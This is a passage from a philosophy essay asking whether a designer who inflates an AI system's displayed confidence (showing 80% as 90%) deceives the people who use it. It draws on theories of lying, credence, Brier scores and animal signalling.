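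The adjusted 90% clearly meets this requirement for the cataloguer who takes it literally. She believes the figure because it is on the screen, and the designer put it there. Suppose instead that the auction house buys a system it knows is overconfident and installs it unaltered, hoping the staff will believe the inflated figures. The house did not produce the figures, just as Andrew did not produce the borrowed book. Still, it seems too generous to conclude that the house deceives nobody. One could reply that the house vouches for the figures by installing the system at work, and that this apparent endorsement is new evidence for the staff.

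The evidence requirement also matters when an AI affects people's confidence in their own work. In the income experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, users' confidence seemed to move towards the AI's. If the same happens to cataloguers, an inflated display might make them too sure of attributions they make alone. Mahon's definition could still apply if they treat the AI's figures as evidence of how sure they can reasonably be about a painting. But if they only pick up its tone of certainty, the process is closer to the drug example than to the book example, and the designer has not deceived them in Mahon's sense, even if he wanted this to happen.

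### Is it enough to hide the real estimate?

All the definitions so far require the victim to end up with a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan call this positive deception and add negative deception, which means making someone lose a true belor preventing them from acquiring one. An example is hiding a section of the newspaper so that another person will not learn of a distant earthquake. Chisholm and Feehan also include omissions, such as failing to correct a child's belief in Santa Claus, and they do not require the deceiver to act intentionally.

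Negative deception adds little for the cataloguer who takes the 90% literally. She fails to learn that the estimate is 80%, but she also has a false belief in its place. The idea matters more for someone who has heard that the auction house raises its figures, but not by how much. When she sees 90%, she concludes only that the real estimate is lower, and everything she believes about the system is true. But she would have believed an honest 80% if the house had a policy of showing one, so the designer has prevented her from learning the estimate, which is negative deception without a false belief.

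It is less clear that the designer deceives the colleague who never looks at the figures, even in this negative sense. An honest display would have left him just as ignorant, so the adjustment has not prevented him from learning anything. If allowing him to go on not knowing the estimate counts as deception by omission, then a designer who shows only the word "Baroque", with no figure, is also a deceiver. One group in the blood-cell experiment saw only the AI's classification of each cell, and it would be odd to say that the researchers deceived them by leaving out the probabilities. A definition that counts such omissions no longer distinguishes replacing 80% with 90% from showing no figure. Without the requirement of intention, it also makes Steffi a deceiver again, because Paul thought of the wrong Lewis.

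Mahon replies that negative deception may not be deception at all, since keeping people ignorant is different from making them mistaken. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga, rather than Tallinn, is mistaken. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases clients' memories of past relationships. The clients lose true beliefs, but Mahon does not think the company deceives them. By this reasoning, the auction house keeps the suspicious cataloguer ignorant about the estimate without deceiving her.

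Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies* distinguishes several ways of not telling people things. Reticence is leaving out information that is not relevant to the exchange, such as one's salary when chatting to a stranger on a plane. Keeping a secret also involves no deception, and it need not affect the other person, who may already know the information. A confidence display is supposed to provide the system's estimate, so a designer who withholds that estimate can't call this reticence. He might call it keeping a secret, but Mahon also writes that withholding information in order to give someone a false belief is at least attempted deception. The designer does this to the literal cataloguer if he wants her to believe the 90%.

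The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because Mahon also classes concealment as a form of deception. The auction house does more than stay silent about the 80%, since it puts a different number where the estimate should be. Even if that were only secret-keeping, the designer could still have done something wrong. Mahon argues that keeping secrets also needs a moral justification, though a weaker one than lying does, and he rejects the common view that secrets, unlike lies, are generally permissible.

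Concealment also matters in the debate about lies that are not meant to convince anyone. Carson gives the example, which he considers a lie without an intention to deceive, of a student who cheated in an exam and tells a dean that he did not. The student thinks the dean knows he is guilty, but the dean punishes only students who confess, so the denial protects him whether or not the dean believes it. Like a designer who cares only about reliance, the student is trying to affect what the dean does.

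Lackey (2013) accepts that people can lie without intending to deceive, but keeps some connection between lying and deception. In her definition, someone who lies states what they believe to be false and intends "to be deceptive" in doing so, which is weaker than intending to deceive. In *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, Krstić (2021) places Lackey among the philosophers who make deception part of lying, but notes that being deceptive in Lackey's sense may involve concealing information from the hearer.

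The student does not seem to conceal anything from a dean who already knows the truth. The designer more plausibly does conceal something, because his users do not know that the estimate is 80%. If displaying "90%" amounts to stating that this is the system's estimate, he states something he believes is false, and he may do so to keep the real figure from them. By Lackey's definition, he could then be lying to users even if they believe nothing he shows them. He could answer that charge better if he kept the calibrated figure available beside the adjusted one, as the researchers in the blood-cell experiment recommend, and told users which was which.

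### What if the designer cares only about what users do?

The traditional definition requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally, so a designer could have a complete defence if he meant to change what users do, not what they believe. Assessing this defence requires separating his goal from his means and from the side effects he foresees. For example, a man who blows up an aircraft in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo has the money as his goal and the destruction of the cargo as his means. The passengers' deaths are a side effect that he knows will happen but doesn't need.

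Philosophers and lawyers sometimes say that he intends the deaths obliquely, meaning that he does not aim at them but foresees them as practically certain. The term "oblique intention" goes back to Jeremy Bentham. One way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask whether the plan would still succeed if the effect somehow did not happen. The man could still collect his money if the passengers survived but not if the cargo did, so the deaths are a side effect and the destruction of the cargo is a means.

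The designer's defence fails this test for the cataloguer who takes the number literally. She follows the advice at 90% because she believes the figure. If she saw the 90% but knew that the estimate was 80%, she would go back to ignoring the advice, and the adjustment would achieve nothing. Her false belief is therefore the designer's means of getting her to follow the advice, even if he has no interest in the belief for its own sake. Similarly, a cheque forger needs a bank clerk to believe that the signature is genuine, even if he doesn't care about the clerk's beliefs for their own sake.

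The designer might reply that he needs the cataloguer to believe only that the advice is worth following, which may well be true, since Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people who saw inflated figures gave more correct answers. But he chose to lead her to that true conclusion through a false belief about the system's estimate. By contrast, a speaker who says something untrue to a listener who distrusts him succeeds only if the listener disbelieves it. The idealised user whom Vodrahalli and colleagues describe doesn't support the designer's reply either, because she adopts the displayed number along with the AI's answer, and this change in her belief is part of how the method is supposed to work.

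There is some evidence that reliance depends on such beliefs in practice. When Li and colleagues warned participants that the AI in the photograph task was overconfident, they switched to its answers much less often than unwarned participants did. If people had been responding to the high numbers without believing them, the warning should have made much less difference. The comparison is imperfect because the warned group also received feedback during practice, and the warning seems to have lowered their trust in the AI generally. Still, a designer who expected his display to work equally well after an honest explanation would have to explain why the display in this study did not.

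The defence is much stronger when users respond to the number without believing it. For example, the cataloguer enters "Baroque" at 90% only to avoid writing a justification for overriding the AI. She might also falsely conclude that the system really was 90% sure, but that would be a by-product of the designer's plan, because the software would require the justification whatever she believed.

The traditional definition does not settle whether someone deceives when he foresees a false belief but does not intend it, because philosophers disagree about whether people intentionally bring about what they merely foresee. Krstić distinguishes intending from foreseeing in discussing Artie, a bar owner who knows that Tony committed a murder but is afraid to testify. Artie believes that he blushes only when he lies, and that the police know this. He tells them that Tony is innocent, hoping that they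 will notice the blush and infer the truth. If they miss it and believe him, he will have misled them against his own intention. Krstić points out that Artie neither intends nor expects to mislead the police. A designer who foresees false beliefs as a by-product is in a weaker position than Artie, because he can claim only that he does not intend them.

How much weaker depends on what he foresees. If he thinks that an occasional user might take the number literally, he is running a risk, and that is not oblique intention. But if hundreds of people will see a figure labelled as the probability that an answer is correct, he can be practically certain that some will believe it, even if he cannot say which ones. Anyone who thinks that oblique intention is enough for deception should say that he deceives those users. Someone who requires the false belief to be a goal or a means should say that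 he misleads them. (Definitions that look to the function of a signal rather than to anyone's intention avoid this choice.)

The designer may not know why the display works. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their adjustment by predicting people's final answers, and a designer could do the same without asking what anyone believed. He might then say that he had no particular way of changing reliance in mind. That is plausible if he has good reason to think that the higher number merely catches people's attention and gets them to look at the painting again, but less so if he knows that many users take displayed probabilities literally and counts their extra reliance towards his target. He could test his explanation by leaving the figure at 80% and adding a plain request to take a second look. If the request changed reliance just as much, he would no longer need the false number. If it did not,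 he would have reason to suspect that his plan worked only if users believed the 90%.

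## Can a shifted degree of confidence be a false belief?

If a cataloguer believes that a painting is Baroque and it turns out to be from the Renaissance, her belief was false. If she was only 90% sure, she had allowed for the possibility that it wasn't Baroque, so it is harder to say what she got wrong. She was further from the truth than someone who was 60% sure and closer to it than someone who was certain. Krauss (2017) says more generally in *Lying, risk and accuracy* that beliefs are true or false, while credences, or degrees of confidence, are more or less accurate. An adjusted display that raises her credence from 80% to 90% therefore seems to fall outside any definition of deception that requires a false belief.

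One response is to treat a credence as a belief about a probability. Being 90% sure that the painting is Baroque would then mean believing that the probability of this is 90%, and that belief could be false. Opponents object that no single kind of probability fits every credence. In the auction house example, the artist finished the painting centuries ago, so there is no physical chance of 80% or 90% that it is Baroque. If "probability" means how often such answers are correct, the belief is about a large group of answers, and if it means the system's estimate, the belief is about a piece of software.

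Williamson (2020) notes in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* that when philosophers discuss what people ought to believe, they usually mean outright belief. A cataloguer can have outright beliefs about the system and only a credence about the painting. The adjustment might therefore give her a false belief about the system, even if her credence in Baroque is not the kind of thing that can be false.

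### What a user might believe on seeing 90%

She might believe that the painting is Baroque. The adjustment can't make this belief false, because it doesn't change the painting's period, but it can lead her to form the belief when she would otherwise have suspended judgement. Suppose she treats a painting's period as settled once her credence passes 0.85. She then remains undecided if the screen shows 80% but believes the answer if it shows 90%. Over a hundred such paintings she forms a hundred new beliefs, about eighty of them true and twenty false, and the designer can't tell which are which.

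She might also believe that about 90% of such answers are correct, which is false if the system's 80% estimate was calibrated. Or she might believe that the system's estimate is 90%, which is false no matter how accurate the system is.

A mistake about an estimate, rather than about the paintings, may be enough for deception, since a mistake about a speaker's opinion seems to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying gives an example. Maximilian, a crime boss, secretly thinks that his henchman Alessandro is a police informant, and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. He wants Alessandro to think that Maximilian believes this, but doesn't intend Alessandro to believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether Maximilian is lying, but the entry treats it as obvious that he is trying to deceive. Chisholm and Feehan go further and hold that the falsehood a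 liar normally tries to get across is that he believes his own statement. An AI's estimate may not be an opinion in the full sense, but a cataloguer uses it as she would use an expert's opinion, and she can be wrong about it in the same way.

### One display and three readers

The adjustment's effect on credence depends on the reader. Suppose three cataloguers see the same answer, "Baroque", from a system whose answers at 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Assume the system has already taken into account everything the cataloguers could see for themselves, so 0.80 is the best credence for each of them.

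The literal reader adopts whatever number she sees. The discounting reader treats displayed probabilities as weaker evidence than their face value. In the log-odds formula that Li and Steyvers fitted to their participants, she has b = 0 and w = 0.63, so a display of 80% gives 0.63 × 1.39 ≈ 0.87, which converts back to about 71%. A display of 90% gives 0.63 × 2.20 ≈ 1.38, or 80%. The threshold reader enters any answer displayed at 85% or more because she would have to write a justification for overriding it, but her credence in Baroque stays at 0.45.

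A standard way of scoring their credences is the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. If an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, a reader with credence q can expect a score of

0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q² = (q − 0.8)² + 0.16.

The 0.16 is unavoidable without better evidence about the painting. The rest is the penalty for having a credence other than 0.8.

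| Reader | Credence at 80% | Credence at 90% | Expected score at 80% | Expected score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| Discounting | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| Threshold | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.283 | 0.283 |

The same adjustment makes the literal reader's credence less accurate, corrects the discounting reader's, and leaves the threshold reader's unchanged. Only the threshold reader is certain to act differently, because she switches from overriding the system to following it. The other two already thought Baroque more likely than Renaissance when the screen showed 80%.

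All three may still believe that the system estimated 90%. The threshold reader only checked whether the number was above 85%, but if asked how sure the system was, she would probably say 90%. If the discounting reader discounts because she thinks AI systems are overconfident, she wrongly takes 90% to be the system's estimate. If she instead suspects the auction house of inflating the figures and guesses that the real one is about 80%, she is right about both the system and the painting. Her credence is 0.80 either way, so nobody could tell from it whether the display gave her a false belief.

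The discounting reader is invented. For the average participant in the dots experiment, who would go from about 83% to 89%, the expected score would worsen from 0.161 to 0.169. In a workforce made up of readers like those in the table, the adjustment worsens each literal reader's expected score by 0.010 and improves each discounting reader's by about 0.009, so it makes their credences less accurate on average if there are more than about nine literal readers for every ten discounting ones. A designer who says that his number corrects for how people read probabilities needs to know something about these proportions.

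The choice of score also matters. If inaccuracy were the absolute distance between a credence and the truth, the expected score would be 0.8 − 0.6q, which falls, and so improves, as q rises. The literal reader would improve from 0.32 to 0.26, and the designer should have shown 100%. That seems strange for something with only an 80% chance of being true. The Brier score avoids this because it is strictly proper, meaning that a person who thinks something 80% likely expects the best score from a credence of exactly 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* covers several arguments about how to measure inaccuracy, two of which single out the Brier score. The slider bonus in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment was not strictly proper, which is why it rewarded people for claiming more certainty than they had.

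### When the answer turns out right or wrong

Expected scores describe what happens on average. For any one painting, raising the reader's credence in Baroque moves her closer to the truth if the painting is Baroque and further from it if it isn't.

| Reader | Score if the answer is right | Score if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Literal, 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.04 to 0.01 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Discounting, 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.04 | 0.50 to 0.64 |

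The adjustment helps both readers with about eighty paintings in a hundred and harms both with the other twenty. The literal reader does worse overall because she loses 0.17 on each of the twenty errors and gains only 0.03 on each correct answer.

Krauss separates these two ways of judging. Epistemic damage is the inaccuracy the listener actually suffers, and it depends on whether the statement is true. Expected epistemic damage is the inaccuracy the speaker expects her to suffer if she trusts him, given his own credence. Krauss uses the expected version to explain why liars are to blame, since people are generally to blame for risks they knowingly impose, whether or not the harm occurs. The designer's own credence is 0.8, so he should expect to damage the literal reader and benefit the discounting one.

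Actual damage is a less convenient test for deception. By that test, the designer would deceive the literal reader about every Renaissance painting and no Baroque one. He would also deceive the discounting reader about the same twenty paintings, although her credence of 0.80 was the best available. She was unlucky with those paintings, and an honest display that she read correctly would have left her in the same position. By contrast, a belief that 90% of such answers are correct is false even on the eighty occasions when the answer is right.

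Individual outcomes are also poor evidence of exaggeration. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020) simulated a rational agent who estimated a coin's bias while listening to a source's misleading predictions, and who adjusted her trust in the source as the results came in. In the longer term, partial lies, which the speaker thinks are probably but not certainly false, did more damage than outright lies, because a source whose lies often come true keeps the listener's trust for longer. The auction house's answers are more likely true than false, so they are not partial lies, but its literal readers might go on trusting the 90% for a long time for the same reason.

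### Is a less accurate credence enough?

Some philosophers think a person can deceive someone by making them more or less confident of something. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili describes Pietro, who has won a lottery and is about to post his ticket to claim the prize. Luca wants to steal the ticket, so he tells Pietro he thinks the address is a different one. He wants Pietro to be unsure enough to go out and check, but not to believe him, because Pietro would then post the ticket to the wrong place. Roy Sorensen, who named such statements "knowledge-lies", argued that they are not meant to deceive. Marsili agrees with Julia Staffel and Don Fallis that in an obvious sense they are, because Luca is trying to undermine Pietro's confidence in something true. Marsili also notes that people are less inclined to act on a belief when they are less confident in it, so Luca can change what Pietro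 does without changing Pietro's mind about the address.

In *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, Fehige and Wessels (2019) treat it as uncontroversial that deceiving someone affects their beliefs in at least one of several ways. These include weakening a true belief and strengthening a false one, although the paradigm case, in their view, is causing a false belief or making one persist.

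A false statement can reduce confidence without giving evidence for a wrong answer. *Knowledge‐lies re‐examined* (2017) proposes that a knowledge-lie aims to make the listener stop trusting everyone's testimony on a question, without providing any evidence about the answer. If Luca told Pietro so many conflicting addresses that Pietro stopped listening to anybody, Pietro would lose his knowledge of the right address, but not because Luca had given him evidence for a wrong one.

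These arguments apply only partly to the auction house's case. Luca knows which address is right, so he knows he is moving Pietro away from the truth, whereas the designer does not know which paintings are Baroque. If deception means making someone surer of a falsehood, the designer deceives the literal reader about roughly one painting in five and makes her surer of a truth about the rest. He deceives her about all of them only if it is deceptive to make someone surer than the evidence warrants.

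Krauss's account of lying is one way to defend that. The usual definition requires liars to believe that what they say is false. Krauss asks us to consider a speaker who is 60% sure that it will rain and says that it won't. She may not be sure enough to count as believing that it will rain, but she expects anyone who trusts her to end up worse informed, which is also what is wrong with an ordinary lie. Requiring outright belief would be like defining theft as taking property worth at least $100. A $40 theft is less serious, but it is wrong for the same reason. Krauss therefore replaces the belief requirement with a "worse-off requirement", under which a speaker lies only if she expects a listener who trusts her to end up with a less accurate credence in what she says.

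His most relevant example is a speaker who is 51% sure of something and states it flatly to a listener who is at 50%. The listener moves to 80%. The speaker has said something she thinks is slightly more likely than not, but by her own estimate she has raised the listener's expected Brier score by 0.084. That is over eight times the expected damage to a literal reader who is told 90% when the system's estimate is 80%. This suggests that an adjustment does the most harm where the system is least certain. One function described earlier turns 80% into 90% but also turns an estimate barely above 50% into 69%. The expected damage to a literal reader is 0.010 in the first case and 0.19² ≈ 0.036 in the second, so a designer who illustrates this function with the first case is showing one of its milder effects.

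### The case for requiring a false belief

Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, replies to Krauss with a case very close to the auction house's. A speaker and a listener both have a credence of 0.8 in a claim. The speaker says that it is true, expecting the listener to become slightly surer. The listener's credence is now too high by the speaker's own estimate, so the statement meets the worse-off requirement, yet the speaker is trying to tell the truth. Krauss does not claim that meeting the requirement is always enough for lying, but Benton points out that Krauss's explanation of blame would still make the speaker as blameworthy as a liar who expected to do the same amount of damage.

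This objection is strong because people rarely attach probabilities to what they say. If foreseeably making listeners' credences less accurate were enough for deception, much ordinary honest conversation would be deceptive. Trpin and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who knows that there is a 70% chance of sun. They see nothing particularly wrong with him saying simply that it will be sunny, although they accept that flat statements about uncertain things foreseeably make credences less accurate. In their view, Krauss's 51% speaker intentionally misleads people if he means to deceive them, and otherwise tells a partial truth.

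Suppose the auction house's display omits the figures and shows only "Baroque". A trusting cataloguer might become 95% sure, with an expected score of 0.183, which is worse than the 0.170 of a literal reader who sees the adjusted 90%. If deception were measured by lost accuracy, the plain answer would be more deceptive. But the plain answer contains nothing false, and she could still ask how sure the system is, a question to which the adjusted 90% is a false answer.

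Trpin and colleagues likewise point out that their forecaster would be lying in the traditional sense if he announced a 50% chance of sun when he believed it was 70%, because he would be stating a probability he didn't believe. So adding a number to a bare answer can make a display more informative, but can also create a way for the display to be false.

Someone might answer that "90%", like "definitely", only shows how firmly the speaker is saying "Baroque". Marsili says that words like "probably" and "certainly" can be understood in two ways. They can be part of what the speaker asserts, so that "certainly p" means that the speaker is certain of p, or they can only express how strongly the speaker is committed to p. He thinks the second use is more common, partly because on the first reading, someone who is 90% sure and says "certainly" is asserting something he knows to be false, and that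 seems too harsh a judgment.

If "90%" works like "certainly", the designer has only overstated his case. Marsili's test for insincerity is whether the speaker is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. The designer is not insincere by this test, because he thinks the painting is probably Baroque. *Gradual Lies* (2026) proposes that the degree of a lie is the difference between the degree of the assertion and the degree of the belief. If the screen presents "Baroque" at strength 0.9 and the designer believes it at 0.8, he has told a very small lie at most. But if the screen reports an estimate, he has stated something he is certain is false, and the lie is about as large as it can be.

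The second interpretation is much more natural for a confidence display. The system has a specific estimate, and users can reasonably expect the figure to be that estimate, whereas the word "certainly" has no exact value for a speaker to misreport. Not every user will expect this, since participants in the chatbot interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* understood "confidence" in several ways. A designer could also avoid the problem by labelling the figure as something other than a probability.

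The same distinction helps with understatement. Marsili notes that people usually judge it less harshly than overstatement, because someone who says "perhaps" when he means "probably" seems prudent and has committed himself to less. But the direction doesn't affect a literal reader's expected Brier score, which is 0.170 whether the designer shows 70% or 90% in place of 80%. The discounting reader does worse when shown 70%, because she lowers it to about 63%, which raises her expected score to 0.189. A figure of 70% is also no vaguer than 80%, so the designer who lowers the figure cannot claim the credit people give to caution, and he too has reported an estimate that the system did not make.

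Inaccurate credences can still matter morally. Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, argues that defining lying and explaining what is wrong with it are separate tasks. A definition should first match the cases people actually call lies, and he thinks the worse-off requirement does not. For example, someone can lie to a listener who is already certain of the same falsehood, so her credence cannot get any worse. He proposes that lies are wrong because they violate a norm of sincerity, and that most are also wrong as attempts to deceive, to a degree that depends on the inaccuracy of the credences they aim to produce. On this view, the Brier scores would help measure how badly the designer treats his readers, once something else had established that he was deceiving them.

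Krauss could partly repair his requirement by comparing the listener's credence with what it would have been after an honest statement, as the table of three readers does. A listener who was certain of a falsehood might have become less certain if the speaker had told the truth. The repair would not help with Benton's other case, in which the speaker is trying to tell the truth.

The two approaches usually agree about the adjusted 90%, because accuracy scores apply to beliefs about the system as well as to beliefs about paintings. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the number on the screen is the system's own estimate. Her credence in the false proposition that the system estimates 90% is then 0.95, which gives a Brier score of about 0.90. If the screen had shown 80%, she would have given that proposition almost no credence and scored close to zero. This loss of accuracy is about ninety times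 what the adjustment causes in the literal reader's credence in Baroque, and it also affects the discounting reader who trusts the display but not the system. Much of the apparent conflict between belief and credence therefore comes from applying one to the painting and the other to the estimate.

A real disagreement remains about users who form no belief about the estimate at all. Imagine a cataloguer who glances at "90%", feels surer than she would have at "80%", and moves on without any view about what the system estimated or how often it is right. Her credence goes from 0.80 to 0.90, and she has no outright false belief unless the painting happens to be from the Renaissance and she now believes otherwise. If deception requires a false belief, the designer has made her overconfident without deceiving her. If a foreseeably less accurate credence is enough, he has deceived her. The second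 verdict seems more plausible when he intends to make her surer than he thinks she should be, since she would hardly be satisfied to hear that she had been too inattentive for him to deceive. (Krstić's later work on deception includes less accurate credences in its definition, and so would count her.)

### Reaching the truth through a false number

A reader who discounts the AI's stated confidence raises the opposite problem, because the false number gives her the right credence. Similarly, a wife might set her husband's clock ten minutes fast so that he will catch his train. His false belief that it is eight o'clock leads him to the true belief that he needs to leave now. She has deceived him about the time but not about whether he needs to leave. If he knows the clock is fast and subtracts ten minutes, she hasn't deceived him about either.

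Some philosophers use the term "altruistic lie" for the case mentioned earlier, in which a speaker says something untrue to a distrustful listener so that she will arrive at the truth. If the plan works, she is right about the facts and right that he doesn't believe his own statement. Her only mistake may be about his motives, because she probably thinks he was trying to fool her.

A cataloguer who suspects the auction house of inflating its figures, and so corrects 90% to 80%, is like this listener or the man who knows about his clock. A cataloguer who accepts 90% as the system's estimate, but thinks that AI systems overrate themselves, is more like the man who doesn't know. If the designer meant her to take the number as the system's estimate, he has deceived her about the system, though not about the painting.

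Krauss discusses a related example from a referee. A speaker has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and knows the listener's is 0.9. He tells her the claim is false, knowing that her evidence will keep her credence from falling much below 0.6. This brings her credence to where he thinks it should be and improves her expected Brier score by 0.09. Krauss thinks most people would not call this a lie, because the speaker wants to make the listener more accurate. If they would, Krauss is willing to accept that his view conflicts with theirs. The example helps the designer only with respect to the painting. The speaker's statement would be harmless overall only if it also left the listener with no false belief about what he thinks, and a listener who trusts him will conclude that he thinks the claim is false.

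True statements can deceive as well. In a joke that was reputedly Freud's favourite, Pavel tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim knows this is true but calls him a liar, complaining that Pavel said "Pinsk" to make him think of Minsk. Pavel told the truth, so he didn't lie. But if Trofim is right about his motives, Pavel was attempting a double bluff, a true statement that the speaker expects the listener to disbelieve.

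An honest confidence display could work in the same way. Suppose a designer wants cataloguers to rely on the system less, and knows that one group reads 80% as about 71%. He considers adding a note that the figures are accurate, but leaves it out because he wants the group to remain too doubtful. Everything on the screen is true, and these cataloguers know what the system estimates, but they believe that such answers are correct only about seven times in ten. The designer meets the traditional definition of deception if he keeps the calibrated 80% on the screen in order to cause that belief, but not if he shows it simply because it is the estimate, even though the group's credences are equally inaccurate in both cases.

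A designer who knew each reader's b and w could go further and choose a number for each of them, using the log-odds formula to find the display that produces a credence of 0.80. The discounting reader would see 90%, the literal reader 80%, and the average participant in the dots experiment about 76%. Nobody could improve on this by the Brier score without more evidence about the painting. But if two of these readers compared screens, they would find different figures for what each had taken to be the same estimate, and at least one of them would have been wrong about what that estimate was.

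## Can someone be deceived when only their actions change?

Biologists routinely say that some fireflies deceive others, though a firefly can't intend anyone to have a false belief. Males of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly, and descend to mate when a *Photinus* female on the ground gives the right answering flash. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, sometimes imitate that answer and eat the males that come down. To explain why this is deception, biologists and philosophers have had to define deception without appealing to the deceiver's intentions, and their definitions often depend on what the victim does. If one of these definitions also works for people, a designer who changes only what cataloguers do might still deceive them.

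### Signals that benefit the sender

The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki proposed one such definition in 2005. Deception occurs when a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller and responds in a way that benefits the signaller. The response must be one that would be appropriate if Y meant X, when X is not the case. For example, the male firefly's descent would be appropriate if the flash meant that a *Photinus* female was waiting, but none is. The definition does not require the receiver to be harmed.

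Birch (2019) objects in *Altruistic Deception* that Searcy and Nowicki's account is too permissive. Fleeing from an alarm call would be appropriate if the call meant that a vehicle full of poachers was coming, but the absence of poachers doesn't make the call deceptive. Whether the call is deceptive depends on what it actually means, and Searcy and Nowicki give no clear way of establishing that.

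The philosopher Brian Skyrms uses probabilities instead of meanings. A signal carries misinformation, in his sense, if it lowers the probability of the actual state of the world or raises the probability of a state that isn't actual. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give his measure of the information in a signal m about a state q as

I(m, q) = log₂(P(q|m)/P(q)),

which is positive when the signal makes the state more probable. Suppose there is an 80% chance that no female is near the male, a 15% chance of a *Photinus* female and a 5% chance of a *Photuris*, and that either kind would answer his flash. (The figures are invented.) An answer rules out the empty meadow and raises the other two probabilities to 75% and 25%. Each is five times what it was, a gain of about 2.3 bits. If the female is a *Photuris*, the answer has made her presence more probable, but it has also made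 the presence of a mate more probable, so it carries misinformation.

Many honest signals carry misinformation in this sense. A display that rounds to the nearest ten shows 80% for estimates of both 78% and 82%, so when the true estimate is 82%, the display also makes 78% more probable. Skyrms therefore also requires that the sender systematically benefit at the receiver's expense, although he thinks it matters little whether the definition includes the receiver's loss.

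Suppose a cataloguer at the auction house can pay a specialist £16 to settle a painting's period for certain, and a wrong entry costs her department £100. The literal reader, who believes whatever number she sees, calls the specialist when the screen shows the accurate figure of 80%, because entering "Baroque" without checking would mean an expected loss of £20. When the screen shows 90% instead, the expected loss seems to be only £10, so she enters "Baroque" without calling. The designer gets the reliance he wanted, and her department loses an average of £4 more on each such painting than if she had called. Skyrms's conditions about benefit and harm are therefore met. They would not be met if the adjustment had improved her decisions, as it seems to have done for the participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study.

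It is less clear that the adjusted figure carries misinformation, because the probabilities in Skyrms's account are objective and need not match anyone's credences. If the auction house shows 90% only when its estimate is 80%, a displayed 90% makes it certain that the estimate is 80%, even if a literal reader believes it is 90%. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same puzzle about someone who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. If a word's meaning is only how it changes probabilities, "dog" seems to mean "probably a dog, but perhaps a tree", and the speaker never lies.

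One reply is to count displays from other systems too. If the cataloguer has used such systems, and most of the 90% figures she has seen matched the system's actual estimate, then seeing 90% does make it more likely that the estimate is 90%. The adjusted figure then works like the flash of a *Photuris* firefly, which succeeds because most such flashes come from real mates.

Mimicry raises a further problem for accounts based on probability. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis point out that the receiver of a mimic's signal learns something true, namely that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. In the meadow example, the male's probabilities become more accurate when a predatory *Photuris* female answers him. Their Brier score, summed over the three possibilities, improves from about 1.57 to 1.13 because he can now rule out an empty meadow. If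 deception meant lost accuracy, she would not be deceiving him. Fallis and Lewis propose a new account of what signals mean, which is supposed to explain how the mimic still misleads the male.

The male's accuracy improves only compared with having no signal. It is fairer to compare the adjusted 90% with the honest 80% that the designer could have shown, which would have left a reader who takes the number literally better informed.

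### Exploiting a useful response

Birch defines deception by why the receiver responds as it does, and requires neither a benefit to the sender nor harm to the receiver. On his account, a deceptive signal prompts an action that the receiver takes because it benefits the receiver in some other situation, not because it does so in the actual one. The signal must make that other situation more probable from the receiver's standpoint. Sending it must also be part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that can be passed on, and selection must have maintained that strategy at least partly because of what receivers do in response.

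The firefly case meets these conditions. Males descend towards such flashes because doing so has led to mating, and a predator's flash gets the same response when there is no mate. The rounded display does not meet them, because a cataloguer responds to a rounded 80% in a way that has worked well enough for estimates of both 78% and 82%, rather than from a habit suited to only one of them.

Birch's best example of deception that helps its victim is the southern pied babbler, a bird of the Kalahari. Adults make a "purr call" when they feed their young, and by 14 days old the nestlings have learned to associate it with food. Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr in the minutes after an alarm call, when they have no food to offer. The fledglings move towards them and away from the predator. They come because purring used to mean food, so Birch counts the call as deceptive even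 though it may save their lives.

This resembles the proposal to adjust an AI's confidence for the user's own good. Suppose that cataloguers learn from an honest display that answers marked 90% are usually right, and the auction house then starts showing 90% beside weaker answers that it wants them to accept. On Birch's account, the house would be exploiting a response that the cataloguers had learned in other circumstances, even if they made better decisions as a result.

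Artiga and Paternotte also reject the requirements that deception benefit the deceiver and harm the deceived, because people tell white lies that help the listener, and some people will do so even at a small cost to themselves. In their account, a state is deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state, or of preventing someone from acquiring information, and it does so. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood, because that explains why animals have them. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives an alarm call misinforms the others without deceiving them, because such calls exist to warn of real predators.

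This account covers deception without any signal, such as an insect's resemblance to a twig, but Birch thinks it is too broad. If "misinformative" is meant in Skyrms's sense, even the rounded display might deceive, provided its function was to put users in the state it puts them in. *Deception as Mimicry*, a later defence of the functional approach, replies to Birch and to Fallis and Lewis. It argues that framing the question in terms of signalling games has encouraged the wrong kind of definition.

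Neither Birch nor Artiga and Paternotte require the sender to benefit or the victim to hold a belief in the full human sense, but both accounts still require something like misinformation.

### Does deception lie in the response?

Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, argue that Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, draws the boundary between manipulation and deception in the wrong place. They hold that deception under uncertainty need not add false premises to the victim's reasoning, but must manipulate her response. They also hold that some manipulation uses a person's reasoning without interfering with it, and they conclude that deception under uncertainty must be covert manipulation.

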